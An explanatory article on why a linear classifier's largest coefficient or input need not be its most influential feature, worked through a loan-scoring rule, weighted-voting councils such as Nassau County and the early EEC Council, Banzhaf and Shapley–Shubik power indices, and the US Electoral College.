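# Why the largest coefficient or the biggest input need not be the most influential feature in a linear classifier

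## How a linear classifier decides, and what influence can mean

A linear classifier puts cases into one of two classes. It multiplies each input, a number describing the case, by a fixed number called a coefficient, then adds the products and compares the sum with a cut-off. Lenders score loan applications this way, and doctors use similar point scores to estimate a patient's risk. A council with weighted votes is also a linear classifier, with yes or no votes as its inputs. Because every number in the rule can be inspected, readers tend to assume that the largest coefficient or the largest input determines the result. That assumption is sometimes right, but it can fail badly even in a loan rule with only three inputs.

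Each input is a feature, written x_i, and the fixed number that multiplies it is its coefficient, w_i (many authors call it a weight). The score of a case is

score = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b

where b is a constant called the intercept. A case falls into one class if its score is zero or more and into the other if its score is below zero, so zero is the threshold. Some authors drop the intercept and compare the sum of products with a number q instead, as Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, do. The two rules are the same when b equals −q. The margin of a case is the distance between its score and the threshold: scores of 0.5 and −0.5 both have a margin of 0.5.

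### Why people read the coefficients

Researchers commonly call linear models interpretable. If feature i increases by one unit while the others stay fixed, the score changes by exactly w_i, whatever the features' values. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) gives this as an important reason for the label, since people can see directly from the coefficients how each feature affects the prediction. A neural network has no such list of fixed effects, because the effect of one input usually depends on all the others.

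If a coefficient is the effect of one unit, it is easy to conclude that the feature with the largest coefficient matters most. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) counts linear models among the transparent ones and adds that comparing coefficients helps people gauge the influence of one input against the others. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison in *Classifying the classifier*. They trained about 13,000 image-recognition networks with randomly chosen settings, discarded the runs that had failed to learn, and fitted linear models that predicted test accuracy from the settings. From the coefficients they concluded that the "single most influential parameter" was the initialization, the method for setting a network's starting values. Their models predict a number rather than a class, but they interpreted the coefficients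 in the same way. That interpretation is fairly safe in their case because nearly all their inputs are 0 or 1 and they drew the settings at random.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a coefficient can be read as a feature's importance only if the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) dispute the label "intrinsically interpretable" because a model that is clear to a practitioner may be nearly opaque to a layperson. They still accept that a higher coefficient means a higher contribution to the prediction once the features are normalised. That can hold only for cases taken together, because the contribution in any single case also depends on the input.

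### A loan rule, worked through

Suppose a lender uses this rule, with income in thousands:

score = 0.05 × income − 1.5 × missed payments + 2 × has an account − 4

The account feature is 1 for applicants who have an account with the lender and 0 for those who do not. The lender approves applicants whose score is zero or above. Among actual applicants, incomes range from 55 to 65, missed payments from 0 to 3, and everyone has an account.

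An applicant has an income of 60 and one missed payment. Income adds 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 to the score, the missed payment subtracts 1.5, the account adds 2, and the intercept subtracts 4. The score is −0.5, so the lender refuses the applicant by a margin of 0.5.

Neither the account nor income makes any difference to who gets a loan, even though the account has the largest coefficient, 2, and income has the largest input, 60, and adds the most to the score. The account adds 2 for everybody, which leaves a score of 0.05 × income − 1.5 × missed payments − 2. Income adds between 2.75 and 3.25, a range of 0.5, while a single missed payment lowers the score by 1.5, three times that range.

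| Missed payments | Score at income 55 | Score at income 60 | Score at income 65 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | approve |
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | refuse |
| 2 | −2.25 | −2.00 | −1.75 | refuse |
| 3 | −3.75 | −3.50 | −3.25 | refuse |

The lender approves every applicant with no missed payments and refuses all the others. It would refuse an applicant with a clean record only if their income fell below 40, and would approve one with a single missed payment only if their income reached 70. No applicant's income is close to either figure.

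The account's coefficient is even less informative. The lender could change it from 2 to 50 and the intercept from −4 to −52 without changing any applicant's score. It could also delete the feature and set the intercept to −2. Since the account never varies, the applicants' records give no reason to prefer one of these versions over another. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) addresses the general problem that classifiers can agree almost perfectly on the cases that occur and still respond differently to a feature, which only cases outside the usual range reveal.

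### Contribution, pivotal features and influence

The example requires three separate measures. A feature's contribution is w_i x_i, the part of one case's score that comes from that feature. The contributions and the intercept add up to the score. A common method for more complicated models multiplies each input by the local rate at which the output changes with it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that in a linear model this product is exactly the feature's contribution.

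A contribution of this kind measures a feature from zero, which is not always a sensible baseline. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) instead multiplies the coefficient by the feature's distance from a reference point. The choice of reference point can reverse the contribution's sign. Suppose the four possible numbers of missed payments are equally common, so that the average is 1.5, and the average income is 60. Measured from the average applicant, the income and the account of the applicant above contribute nothing, and the missed payment contributes −1.5 × (1 − 1.5) = +0.75. The missed payment is the only thing keeping this applicant from a loan, but it now counts in their favour because the average applicant has a worse record. The calculation correctly explains how the applicant's score differs from the average applicant's, but few refused applicants would ask about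 that difference.

A feature is pivotal in a case if changing it to another possible value, with everything else fixed, would change the class. A value is possible if it occurs among applicants. For the applicant with one missed payment, the score stays below zero at any income from 55 to 65, so income is not pivotal. Every applicant has an account, so the account cannot be pivotal either. Missed payments are pivotal, since a clean record would bring the score to 1.0. If people without accounts began to apply, the account would become pivotal for everyone with a clean record, even with the same coefficients, because losing 2 points would push each of them below zero.

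A pivotal feature explains a decision but may not give the applicant a way to reverse it, because a "possible" change is not always one the applicant can make. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) gives the example of recent delinquencies, which have already happened by the time someone applies, so advice to change them would be of little use.

Influence extends the idea from one case to many. It is the chance, over cases, that the class changes when one feature's value is replaced with a random draw from that feature's own distribution and the other features stay the same. This definition comes from Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. In the loan example, income and the account have an influence of zero. For missed payments, let p be the share of applicants with a clean record. The class changes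 when someone with a clean record draws a bad one, or the reverse, so the influence is 2p(1 − p). If the four counts of missed payments are equally common, p is 1/4 and the influence is 3/8.

| Feature | Coefficient | Input | Contribution | Pivotal for this applicant | Influence over all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.05 | 60 | 3.0 | no | 0 |
| Missed payments | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | yes | 0.375 |
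| Account | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | no | 0 |

Rare values add little to a feature's influence because the random draw seldom picks them. If one applicant in a thousand earned 72, regardless of payment record, income would become pivotal for a quarter of all applicants, since an income of 72 would save anyone with one missed payment from rejection. But the influence of income would rise only from zero to about 1 in 2,000.

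Coefficients do rank features by influence under some conditions. Datta and colleagues show that if every feature is spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, a feature with a larger coefficient in absolute value has at least as much influence as one with a smaller coefficient. The loan features don't meet this condition because income ranges over ten units, missed payments range over three, and the account doesn't vary.

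Even when the condition holds, the result only compares features within one classifier, so it does not imply that raising a feature's coefficient raises its influence. The same authors give a classifier with a single feature x, spread evenly from 0 to 1, which assigns the positive class when wx is at least q. A share q/w of cases falls below the cut-off, so the influence is 2(q/w)(1 − q/w), the same expression as for missed payments. With q at 1, a coefficient of 1.25 gives an influence of 0.32 and a coefficient of 2 gives 0.5, the maximum. A coefficient of 10 gives only 0.18, because nine cases in ten are positive and a fresh draw of x seldom changes the class.

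### Different questions about the same feature

People who disagree about which feature matters most are often answering different questions. For example, one person may be asking about a single case and another about all cases. In the loan example, redrawing the value for missed payments changes the decision a quarter of the time for the applicant who has one missed payment, and three quarters of the time for an applicant with a clean record. The average over all applicants is 3/8, which is not the rate for either of them.

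Different papers use "global" and "local" in opposite ways. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the coefficient a global attribution, because it is the same for every case, and the coefficient times the input a local one. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the coefficient local, because it describes the effect of a tiny change around the present input, and the product global, because it describes the feature's whole effect compared with a baseline. Its example is a model of future capital, 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar adds $10 in the second investment but only $1.05 in the first. Yet someone who has put $1,000 into the first and $50 into the second will get $1,050 from the first and $500 from the second. Both measures are right,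 but the coefficients are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar and the products for explaining where the money came from.

A second distinction is between the score and the decision. Contributions divide up the score, but the lender's decision depends only on which side of zero the score falls. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example of the difference. Three yes-or-no features A, B and C produce the score A + B + 10AC + 10BC, and the system acts when the score is at least 1. When all three are present, the score is 22. The paper divides this score using Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when that feature is added, averaged over every order of adding the features. C receives 10, and A and B receive 6 each. But C never affects the decision, because the score is already at least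 1 if A or B is present, and C adds nothing if both are absent.

Their score is not linear because it multiplies features together, but the gap does not depend on that multiplication, since the linear loan rule shows it too. The loan rule also shows the reverse. For an applicant with no missed payments, that feature contributes −1.5 × 0 = 0 to the score, less than any other feature, yet a single missed payment would have led to a refusal. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the parallel example of a black pixel in an image, which contributes zero because its value is zero but can still be important.

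The last distinction is between what the model uses and what predicts the class in the world. Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a moving company that screens job applicants by computer. The system's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. An analyst sees that the system approves 20% of women. She replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the number approved stays the same. When she does this with lifting ability, more women are approved. So the system uses lifting ability and ignores gender, although gender on its own would predict its decisions quite well. The difference could matter in court, where a company may be able to defend a test of lifting ability as a business necessity.

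Experimenting on a classifier's inputs shows what drives its decisions, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues caution that it does not necessarily show what causes the real-world outcome. Under the loan rule, missed payments determine every decision. To find out whether they also predict who will fail to repay, the lender would need repayment records, ideally including some from people it would normally refuse.

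## Councils with weighted votes: why votes and power differ

Under the loan rule, income and the account had no influence because they varied too little to change a decision. Every member of a council can vote either way, but a member with a sizeable share of the votes may be unable to change any outcome.

In a council with weighted votes, each member casts a fixed number of votes, the member's weight, all for or all against a proposal. The proposal passes if the votes in favour reach the quota. Let x_i be 1 if member i votes yes and 0 if member i votes no. The proposal passes when

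w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n − q ≥ 0

This voting rule is a linear classifier with the weights as coefficients and −q as the intercept. It is usually written as [q; w_1, …, w_n], so [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] is a council of four members with seven votes between them and a quota of 4.

A member with weight w_i is pivotal when the other members' yes votes total at least q − w_i but less than the quota q. A larger weight widens this range, but it makes the member pivotal in more cases only if the other members' votes can add up to a total in the added part of the range.

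### Nassau County

The Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, used weighted votes from 1917, according to the federal appeals ruling *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (Second Circuit, 1984). The town of Hempstead had two supervisors. The towns of Oyster Bay and North Hempstead and the cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove had one each.

Textbooks usually give the 1964 weights as 31 and 31 for Hempstead, 28 for Oyster Bay, 21 for North Hempstead and 2 for each city. *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index* uses these weights and sets the quota at 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest members can pass a proposal, since even 31 + 28 is 59. None of the three can pass one without another of them, because 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 is only 56. North Hempstead's 21 votes and the cities' votes can therefore never change an outcome. Another version has weights of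 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 and a quota of 16, which also lets any two of the three largest members decide everything.

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, attacked such systems in a 1965 article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled that each person's vote should be worth as nearly as possible the same as anyone else's, and weighted votes looked like a way to comply. Instead of counting votes, Banzhaf measured a legislator's power by the number of voting combinations in which that legislator could alter the outcome by changing his vote, and he compared two legislators by the ratio of their numbers (quoted in Felsenthal and Machover, 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*). On the textbook figures, North Hempstead's number is zero.

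The New York Court of Appeals adopted this standard in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* in 1967. Its judges gave the example of a legislator who represents 60% of the population and casts 60% of the votes, but has all the power under simple majority rule.

The textbook figures for Nassau do not fit the court records. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), Hempstead had 57.12% of the county's population but only 49.6% of the Board's vote, and the county charter barred any town from casting more than half. Hempstead's 62 votes would be 53.9% of the textbook total of 115, which is above the limit, but they are exactly 49.6% of 125. The county probably first allotted 125 votes by population, which would have given Hempstead about 71, and then withheld enough of them to satisfy the charter. If the Board also counted its majority out of 125, the quota was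 63, and every member had some power.

| Member | Votes | Pivotal combinations, quota 58 | Pivotal combinations, quota 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (first supervisor) | 31 | 16 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Hempstead (second supervisor) | 31 | 16 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 16 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 0 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Long Beach | 2 | 0 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 0 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

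So the claim that three members had no power may rest on the wrong quota. The judges did not need to settle this, because they struck the plan down on the ground that Hempstead had most of the people but less than half of the votes. *Jackson v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (US District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 1993) recounts that a lower appeals court had already decided it did not need evidence on voting power.

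In 1972 the county wrote Banzhaf's idea into law. The law required each municipality's share of voting power to approximate its share of the population, and it defined power as the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote. The new weights were 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2, with a quota of 71. Residents sued again, calling the plan a "warmed over version" of the old one. If the old quota was 63, they were right, because the same combinations of members pass a proposal under both plans. The state's highest court still upheld the plan in 1973.

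Under these laws, a one-vote difference also had inconsistent effects on power. The 1972 law gave Long Beach 3 votes and Glen Cove 2, and each was pivotal in 3 of 32 combinations. A 1982 law gave Long Beach 7 votes and Glen Cove 6, with a quota of 65. Long Beach was again pivotal in 3 combinations, but Glen Cove was pivotal in only one.

All these counts treat the two Hempstead supervisors as independent, which is doubtful for two officials from the same town. If they always voted together under the 1972 law, they would have 70 votes, one short of the quota, and the other members could pass nothing without them. Each of the other four members would be pivotal only when Hempstead voted yes and the remaining three voted no, which is one of the 16 combinations of the others' votes. Oyster Bay, with 32 votes, would therefore have no more power than Glen Cove, with 2. The plaintiffs in the 1993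 case argued that the Supreme Court had rejected Banzhaf's method in 1989 as "an unrealistic approach".

### Luxembourg's single vote

The European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, began in 1958 with six members. In its Council of Ministers, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

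Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the other five cast exactly 11 votes in favour. This could never happen, because their weights were all even and so their total was always even. Luxembourg was therefore a dummy, a voter whose choice can never change the outcome. Any weight from zero up to just under 2 would have led to the same decisions.

Luxembourg's power depended on the other states' votes and the quota as well as its own vote. *Voting power*, a post on the mathematical blog Numbers and Shapes, points out that Luxembourg would have gained power if another state with one vote had joined. With the quota still at 12, the newcomer's vote could bring a total of 10 up to 11, and Luxembourg could then supply the twelfth. Lowering the quota to 11 instead would have had a larger effect. A proposal would then have needed all three large states, or two of them and any two of the small ones. Luxembourg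 would have been pivotal in 6 of 32 combinations, exactly as often as Belgium, which had twice its weight. Similarly, a small change to a classifier's intercept can give a feature that had no influence as much influence as another, without changing any coefficient.

Luxembourg did have a say under the Council's other voting rules. It had a veto wherever the treaty required unanimity. When a measure did not come from a proposal by the Commission, the Community's executive, the treaty also required at least four members in favour. If the three large states were the only other members in favour, Luxembourg could be the fourth.

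### Two ways to measure voting power

The Banzhaf measure of a member's power is the share of the other members' voting combinations in which that member is pivotal. A council of n members has 2^(n−1) such combinations for each member. In [4; 3, 2, 1, 1], call the members A, B, C and D, in order of weight. There are eight combinations for each member:

- A is pivotal when the others cast 1, 2 or 3 votes in favour. That covers every combination except the one where all three vote no and the one where all three vote yes, so A is pivotal in 6 of 8.
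- B is pivotal when the others cast 2 or 3 votes in favour. Either A votes yes alone, or C and D vote yes without A, so B is pivotal in 2 of 8.
- C is pivotal when the others cast exactly 3. Either A votes yes alone, or B and D vote yes without A, so C is also pivotal in 2 of 8. The same holds for D.

B has twice as many votes as C but the same power. A has three times as many votes as C and three times the power, but it also has three times B's power with only 1.5 times B's votes.

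Dividing each member's count by the total gives the Banzhaf index, and the members' indices add up to 1. Here A has 6/12 and the others have 2/12 each. Felsenthal and Machover warn against using these shares to compare different voting rules, because the total can vary between rules. In their example, three members with one vote each must all agree, and a fourth has no vote. Each of the three has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4 and an index of 1/3. If the fourth member gains a vote while the quota stays at 3, each original member is pivotal more often and its measure rises to 3/8, but its index falls to 1/4.

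Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed an equivalent measure before Banzhaf, in 1946, when the new United Nations had raised hopes of a world assembly. He took a voter's chance of being on the winning side and subtracted one half. A pivotal voter always gets the outcome they vote for, while a voter who is not pivotal gets it half the time if votes are even and independent. So A's chance of being on the winning side is 6/8 + 1/2 × 2/8 = 7/8, which is 3/8 above one half. For B, C and D the chance is 5/8, or 1/8 above one half.

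Penrose's numbers also equal the members' influence as defined in the previous section. Redrawing a member's vote at random changes it half the time, and a changed vote alters the outcome only if the member is pivotal, so influence is half the Banzhaf measure. Datta and colleagues include this factor of one half in their definition of the Banzhaf value, so their figures are half the usual ones.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different measure in 1954, based on the orders in which members could join the yes side one at a time. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member brings the total up to the quota. In this council, A does so when it joins second or third, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders. B, C and D each do so in 4.

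| Member | Weight | Pivotal combinations | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 of 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| B | 2 | 2 of 8 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| C | 1 | 2 of 8 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| D | 1 | 2 of 8 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/8 |

The two indices agree here but can differ widely elsewhere. Suppose one shareholder holds 400 of a company's 1,000 shares, 600 others hold one each, and a motion needs 501 votes. In a random order, the large shareholder completes the majority if between 101 and 500 small shareholders come first. That covers 400 of the 601 possible positions, so the Shapley–Shubik index is about 0.67. If everyone instead votes yes or no with even odds, the number of small shareholders in favour averages 300 and rarely differs from that by more than 40. This is well within the range from 101 to 500, so the large shareholder is pivotal almost every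 time and has a Banzhaf measure of nearly 1. Datta and colleagues explain that the indices differ because random combinations nearly always contain about half of the voters, while random orders make every size of group equally likely.

Felsenthal and Machover trace the two measures to different ideas of power. Penrose and Banzhaf meant influence over whether a proposal passes, while Shapley and Shubik meant a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. If three members have one vote each, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each of them 1/3 whether the council requires a majority or unanimity. The Banzhaf measure falls from 1/2 under majority rule to 1/4 under unanimity, because a single member changes the outcome less often when everyone must agree. A classifier has no prize to divide, so the Banzhaf measure is the natural counterpart of a feature's influence, although people also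 commonly use Shapley values to attribute one person's result to the features.

The Banzhaf measure also assumes that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. In 1965 Banzhaf denied making any assumption about how likely each combination of votes was. Felsenthal and Machover reply that without such an assumption he had no reason to count every combination equally, and by 1968 he was calling all combinations equally likely in advance. This assumption may be sensible for judging a constitution before anyone knows who will sit on the council, but it poorly describes voters with settled loyalties, such as the safe states in a US presidential election.

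### Different weights, the same decisions

The council [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] makes the same decision as [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] in every case. In both councils, a proposal passes if A and at least one other member support it, or if B, C and D all do. Yet B has the same weight as C in the first council and twice C's weight in the second.

The first version allows an even wider gap between votes and power. With the quota at 4 and the other weights unchanged, B's weight can be anything from 2 up to just under 3 without changing anyone's power. At 2.9, B has almost as many votes as A, but A is still pivotal three times as often, and B has only the same power as C, which has about a third of its votes.

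The loan example was similarly ambiguous because everyone in the lender's records had an account, but more varied records would have resolved that. No record of votes could distinguish the two councils here, since they reach the same decision for all 16 possible combinations of votes. Likewise, when an analyst fits a linear classifier to yes-or-no features, many sets of coefficients may produce the same decisions, so something other than the decisions must determine which set the analyst gets.

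### When a larger coefficient does mean more influence

B has the same power as C. It could not have less, because Datta and colleagues proved that, among independent features spread evenly over the same range, a feature with a larger coefficient (ignoring sign) never has less influence.

The proof for positive coefficients rearranges values. Take two features with coefficients 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1.8. Suppose the first feature is 0.6 and the second is 0.1, so the weighted sum is 1.3, and a newly drawn value is 0.7. Replacing the second feature's value with 0.7 raises the sum to 1.9 and changes the class, even though that feature has the smaller coefficient. Replacing the first feature's value instead raises the sum only to 1.5, which leaves the class unchanged.

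Swapping the two starting values makes the first feature 0.1 and the second 0.6, so the weighted sum is 0.8. Giving the new draw of 0.7 to the first feature raises the sum to 2.0 and changes the class, while giving it to the second feature does not change the class. This case is as likely as the one before the swap, and only the feature with the larger coefficient matters in it.

Exchanging the two features' starting values sometimes fails. If they start at 0.8 and 0.1 and the fresh draw is 0.3, only the second feature can change the class, and the exchange doesn't let the first change it. The proof then rotates all three numbers, so that the first feature starts at 0.1, the second starts at 0.3, and 0.8 becomes the fresh draw. Giving 0.8 to the first feature raises the sum from 0.5 to 1.9.

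Datta and colleagues show that one of these two rearrangements always works, and that no two original cases lead to the same rearranged case. Each case in which only the smaller coefficient matters therefore has its own equally likely counterpart in which only the larger coefficient matters. This part of the argument requires the values to be independent draws from one distribution, but that distribution need not be even, so this part also covers council members who all have the same odds of voting yes.

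The theorem is stated in both directions, so equal influence would imply coefficients of equal size. That implication fails for yes-or-no inputs, since B and C have equal influence despite weights of 2 and 1. A feature with a smaller positive coefficient can have strictly more influence only if the features have different distributions or depend on one another.

When members' votes are dependent, the member with the most votes can be the only one with no influence. Suppose B, C and D always vote alike in [4; 3, 2, 1, 1], while A votes independently. Together they cast either 0 or 4 votes in favour, so A's 3 votes never change the outcome. B, C and D are each pivotal whenever they disagree with A, which is half the time if the odds are even.

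A reversal in a single case needs no special conditions. If A votes no and the other three vote yes, the proposal passes with exactly the 4 votes it needs. Any of the three could defeat it by switching sides, but the result would be the same if A switched.

Councils have no negative weights, but classifiers often have negative coefficients. The theorem covers them because an even spread between 0 and 1 stays the same when reversed, whereas a skewed distribution changes. For example, if x_1 and x_2 each independently equal 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, the rule x_1 − 2x_2 ≥ 1 is positive only when x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0. The first feature is pivotal when x_2 is 0, which is 80% of the time, and the second is pivotal when x_1 is 1, which is 20% of the time. Their influences are 0.256 and 0.064, so the feature whose coefficient is half as large in magnitude has four times the influence.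 Replacing x_2 with 1 − x_2 would make both coefficients positive, but the two features would then have different distributions.

In the earlier single-feature example, raising the coefficient from 2 to 10 lowered the feature's influence. That influence is 2(q/w)(1 − q/w), which is largest when q/w is one half, so it rises with the coefficient w until w = 2q and falls after that (the paper prints the condition as q = 2w, a slip that its next line corrects). In a council with a fixed quota, however, raising a member's weight cannot lower that member's influence, because it only widens the range of totals at which the member is pivotal and does not change the member's odds of voting yes.

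### Large councils

In large councils, power is often close to proportional to weight. If many members vote independently at even odds, the total weight of the others' yes votes roughly follows a bell curve. A member is pivotal when that total falls just below the quota, in a range as wide as the member's own weight. If the range is narrow compared with the curve, the chance of this is about the width of the range times the height of the curve there. A member with a weight of 10 then has about twice the power of a member with a weight of 5.

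Penrose outlined a proof of this in 1952 for councils with a quota of half the total, many members and no member with a large share of the votes. Felsenthal and Machover report that the proof is faulty, because those conditions are not sufficient, but that the result holds in a wide variety of cases. It can fail when nearly everyone has 2 votes. In a council where 100 members have 2 votes each and one has 1, a simple majority is 101 votes. The member with one vote is pivotal when exactly 50 of the others vote yes, a chance of about 8%, and each of the others is pivotal equally often. If one more member with 2 votes joins, the majority rises to 102 and the single vote never matters, for the same reason as Luxembourg's. Each further member with 2 votes switches the single vote between equal power and none, so the ratio of powers never settles near one half, the ratio of the weights.

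When the weights are more varied, power can be nearly proportional to votes even in a small body. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, feared that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover checked the 13 state delegations, which had from 1 to 10 members, and found that their Banzhaf power was almost exactly proportional to their votes. The Mathematics Democracy Institute finds a similar match in the modern Electoral College, where the big states have a slightly larger share of the power than of the votes.

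Power depends on the quota as well as the number of members. If a proposal needs every vote, each member is pivotal only when all the others vote yes, so all members have the same power, whatever their weights and however large the council.

Without conditions on the weights, a member's share of the votes guarantees very little about its power. In a council with weights of 51 and 49 and simple majority rule, the second member has nearly half the votes and no power. In a council with weights of 49, 49 and 2, any two members can pass a proposal, so the member with 2% of the votes has as much power as either of the others.

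Under simple majority rule, if no member has a majority alone, a dummy (a member with no power) must hold less than a quarter of the votes. Let T be the total held by the other members. However they split, the larger side must lead by more than the dummy's weight, or the dummy could decide the result. But the others can always split with a gap of at most T/3. If one of them holds more than T/3, putting that member against all the rest gives such a split. If none does, adding the members one at a time to whichever side is smaller leaves a gap no larger than the largest single weight. The dummy's weight is therefore less than T/3, which is less than a quarter of the full total. Weights of 9, 9, 9 and 8 come close to this limit. A majority is 18 of 35, so any two of the first three members can pass a proposal, and the fourth has 23% of the votes but no power.

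## The US Electoral College: why close states decide more than large safe ones

In the Electoral College, which elects the US President, a state's power would be nearly proportional to its electoral votes if every state were equally likely to support either party, but most states favor one party. California has voted Democratic in every presidential election since 1992, and campaigns focus far more on Wisconsin, which has less than a fifth of California's electoral votes.

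### The College as a weighted vote

The Electoral College has 538 electors. Each state has one for each of its senators and representatives in Congress, and Washington, D.C. has 3. For the 2024 and 2028 elections, California has 54, Texas 40, Florida 30, New York 28, Pennsylvania 19, Ohio 17, Wisconsin 10 and the smallest states 3 each. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the candidate who wins its popular vote.

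Let x_i be 1 if state i votes Democratic and 0 if it votes Republican, and let w_i be its number of electors. Counting Washington, D.C. as a state, the Democrat wins when

w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_51 x_51 − 270 ≥ 0

This is a linear classifier with the elector counts as coefficients and −270 as the intercept. It treats a 269–269 tie as a Democratic loss, although the House of Representatives would decide the outcome. Maine and Nebraska award some electors by congressional district, so they fit the rule if each district counts as a separate member with one vote.

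California has the most voting power based on elector counts alone. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) puts California's share of the total Banzhaf power at about 11.36% and each of the smallest states' share at 0.55%.

In their 2016 paper on algorithmic transparency, Datta and colleagues use the Electoral College to explain why a feature's influence needs measuring. They write that California and Texas have more electors, but swing states like Pennsylvania and Ohio tend to have more power over the result. They give no calculation, and the usual voting power indices would rank California and Texas above Pennsylvania and Ohio. A measure can support their claim only if it accounts for how the states actually vote.

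### A large voter who rarely changes sides

The council [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] shows how much difference this can make. Redrawing a member's vote from that member's usual voting pattern changes the outcome only if the new vote differs from the old one and the other votes do not already decide the result.

As with clean records in the loan rule, if a member votes yes with probability p, the new vote differs from the old one with probability 2p(1 − p). When members vote independently, this has no bearing on how the others vote, so the two chances multiply:

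influence = 2p(1 − p) × chance that the others leave the result open

At even odds the first factor is 1/2, so the largest member, A, has an influence of 0.375 and each of the others has 0.125, as found earlier.

Now suppose A votes yes 99% of the time and the others still vote at even odds. The first factor for A falls to 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, and its influence falls to about 0.015. Changing A's vote would still change the council's decision 75% of the time.

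The influence of the other three stays at 0.125. B, for example, is pivotal when C and D both vote the opposite way from A, which happens a quarter of the time however A votes. So the member with the most votes now has about an eighth of the influence of a member with one vote.

A different quota would have raised the others' influence. If the council needs 5 votes instead of 4, nothing can pass without A, and B is pivotal in 3 of 8 combinations. Once A's 3 votes are almost certain, the proposal needs only 2 more. B can supply them alone, so it is pivotal unless C and D both vote yes. B's influence roughly doubles, from 0.19 to 0.37. A reliable member, like the account in the loan rule, adds about the same amount to the score every time, which in effect moves the threshold for everyone else.

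### Which states were close in 2024

Analysts of the Electoral College often treat the safe states as settled and study only the close ones. *Electoral Susceptibility* (2012) does this with all but ten states, which leaves 1,024 combinations of results. The Democrat needed 49 electors from those ten states and won at least that many in 741 of the combinations.

In 2024 both campaigns concentrated on seven states: Pennsylvania, North Carolina, Georgia, Michigan, Arizona, Wisconsin and Nevada. Donald Trump won all seven, most of them by about 3 points or less, and beat Kamala Harris by 312 electors to 226. Treating these seven as the close states is partly a judgement, since New Hampshire and Minnesota finished closer than Arizona.

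If every other state is certain, Harris starts with 226 electors and needs 44 of the 93 that the seven states hold. Suppose each candidate has an even chance of winning each of the seven, independently of the others. The table shows, for each state, how many of the 128 possible combinations of results would have a different winner if that state switched sides.

| State | Electors | Margin in 2024, in points | Pivotal combinations | Influence |
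|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 1.7 | 62 of 128 | 0.24 |
| North Carolina | 16 | 3.2 | 42 of 128 | 0.16 |
| Georgia | 16 | 2.2 | 42 of 128 | 0.16 |
| Michigan | 15 | 1.4 | 42 of 128 | 0.16 |
| Arizona | 11 | 5.5 | 26 of 128 | 0.10 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 0.9 | 26 of 128 | 0.10 |
| Nevada | 6 | 3.1 | 14 of 128 | 0.05 |
| California | 54 | 20 | 71 of 128 | 0 |
| Texas | 40 | 14 | 56 of 128 | 0 |
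| Ohio | 17 | 11 | 38 of 128 | 0 |

A switch by California would change the winner more often than a switch by any other state in the table. California still has no influence, because the calculation treats its result as certain. Giving it a more realistic one-in-a-thousand chance of voting Republican would raise its influence to only about 0.001, a fiftieth of Nevada's.

The same thing happens in actual results. In 2020 Joe Biden won by 306 electors to 232, and California, then with 55, was the only state whose switch would have reversed the outcome. Few people would say California decided the election, because nobody seriously expected it to vote Republican. In 2024 no single state was pivotal, since Trump would have had 272 electors even without Texas, the largest state he won. But Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin together would have given Harris exactly the 270 she needed.

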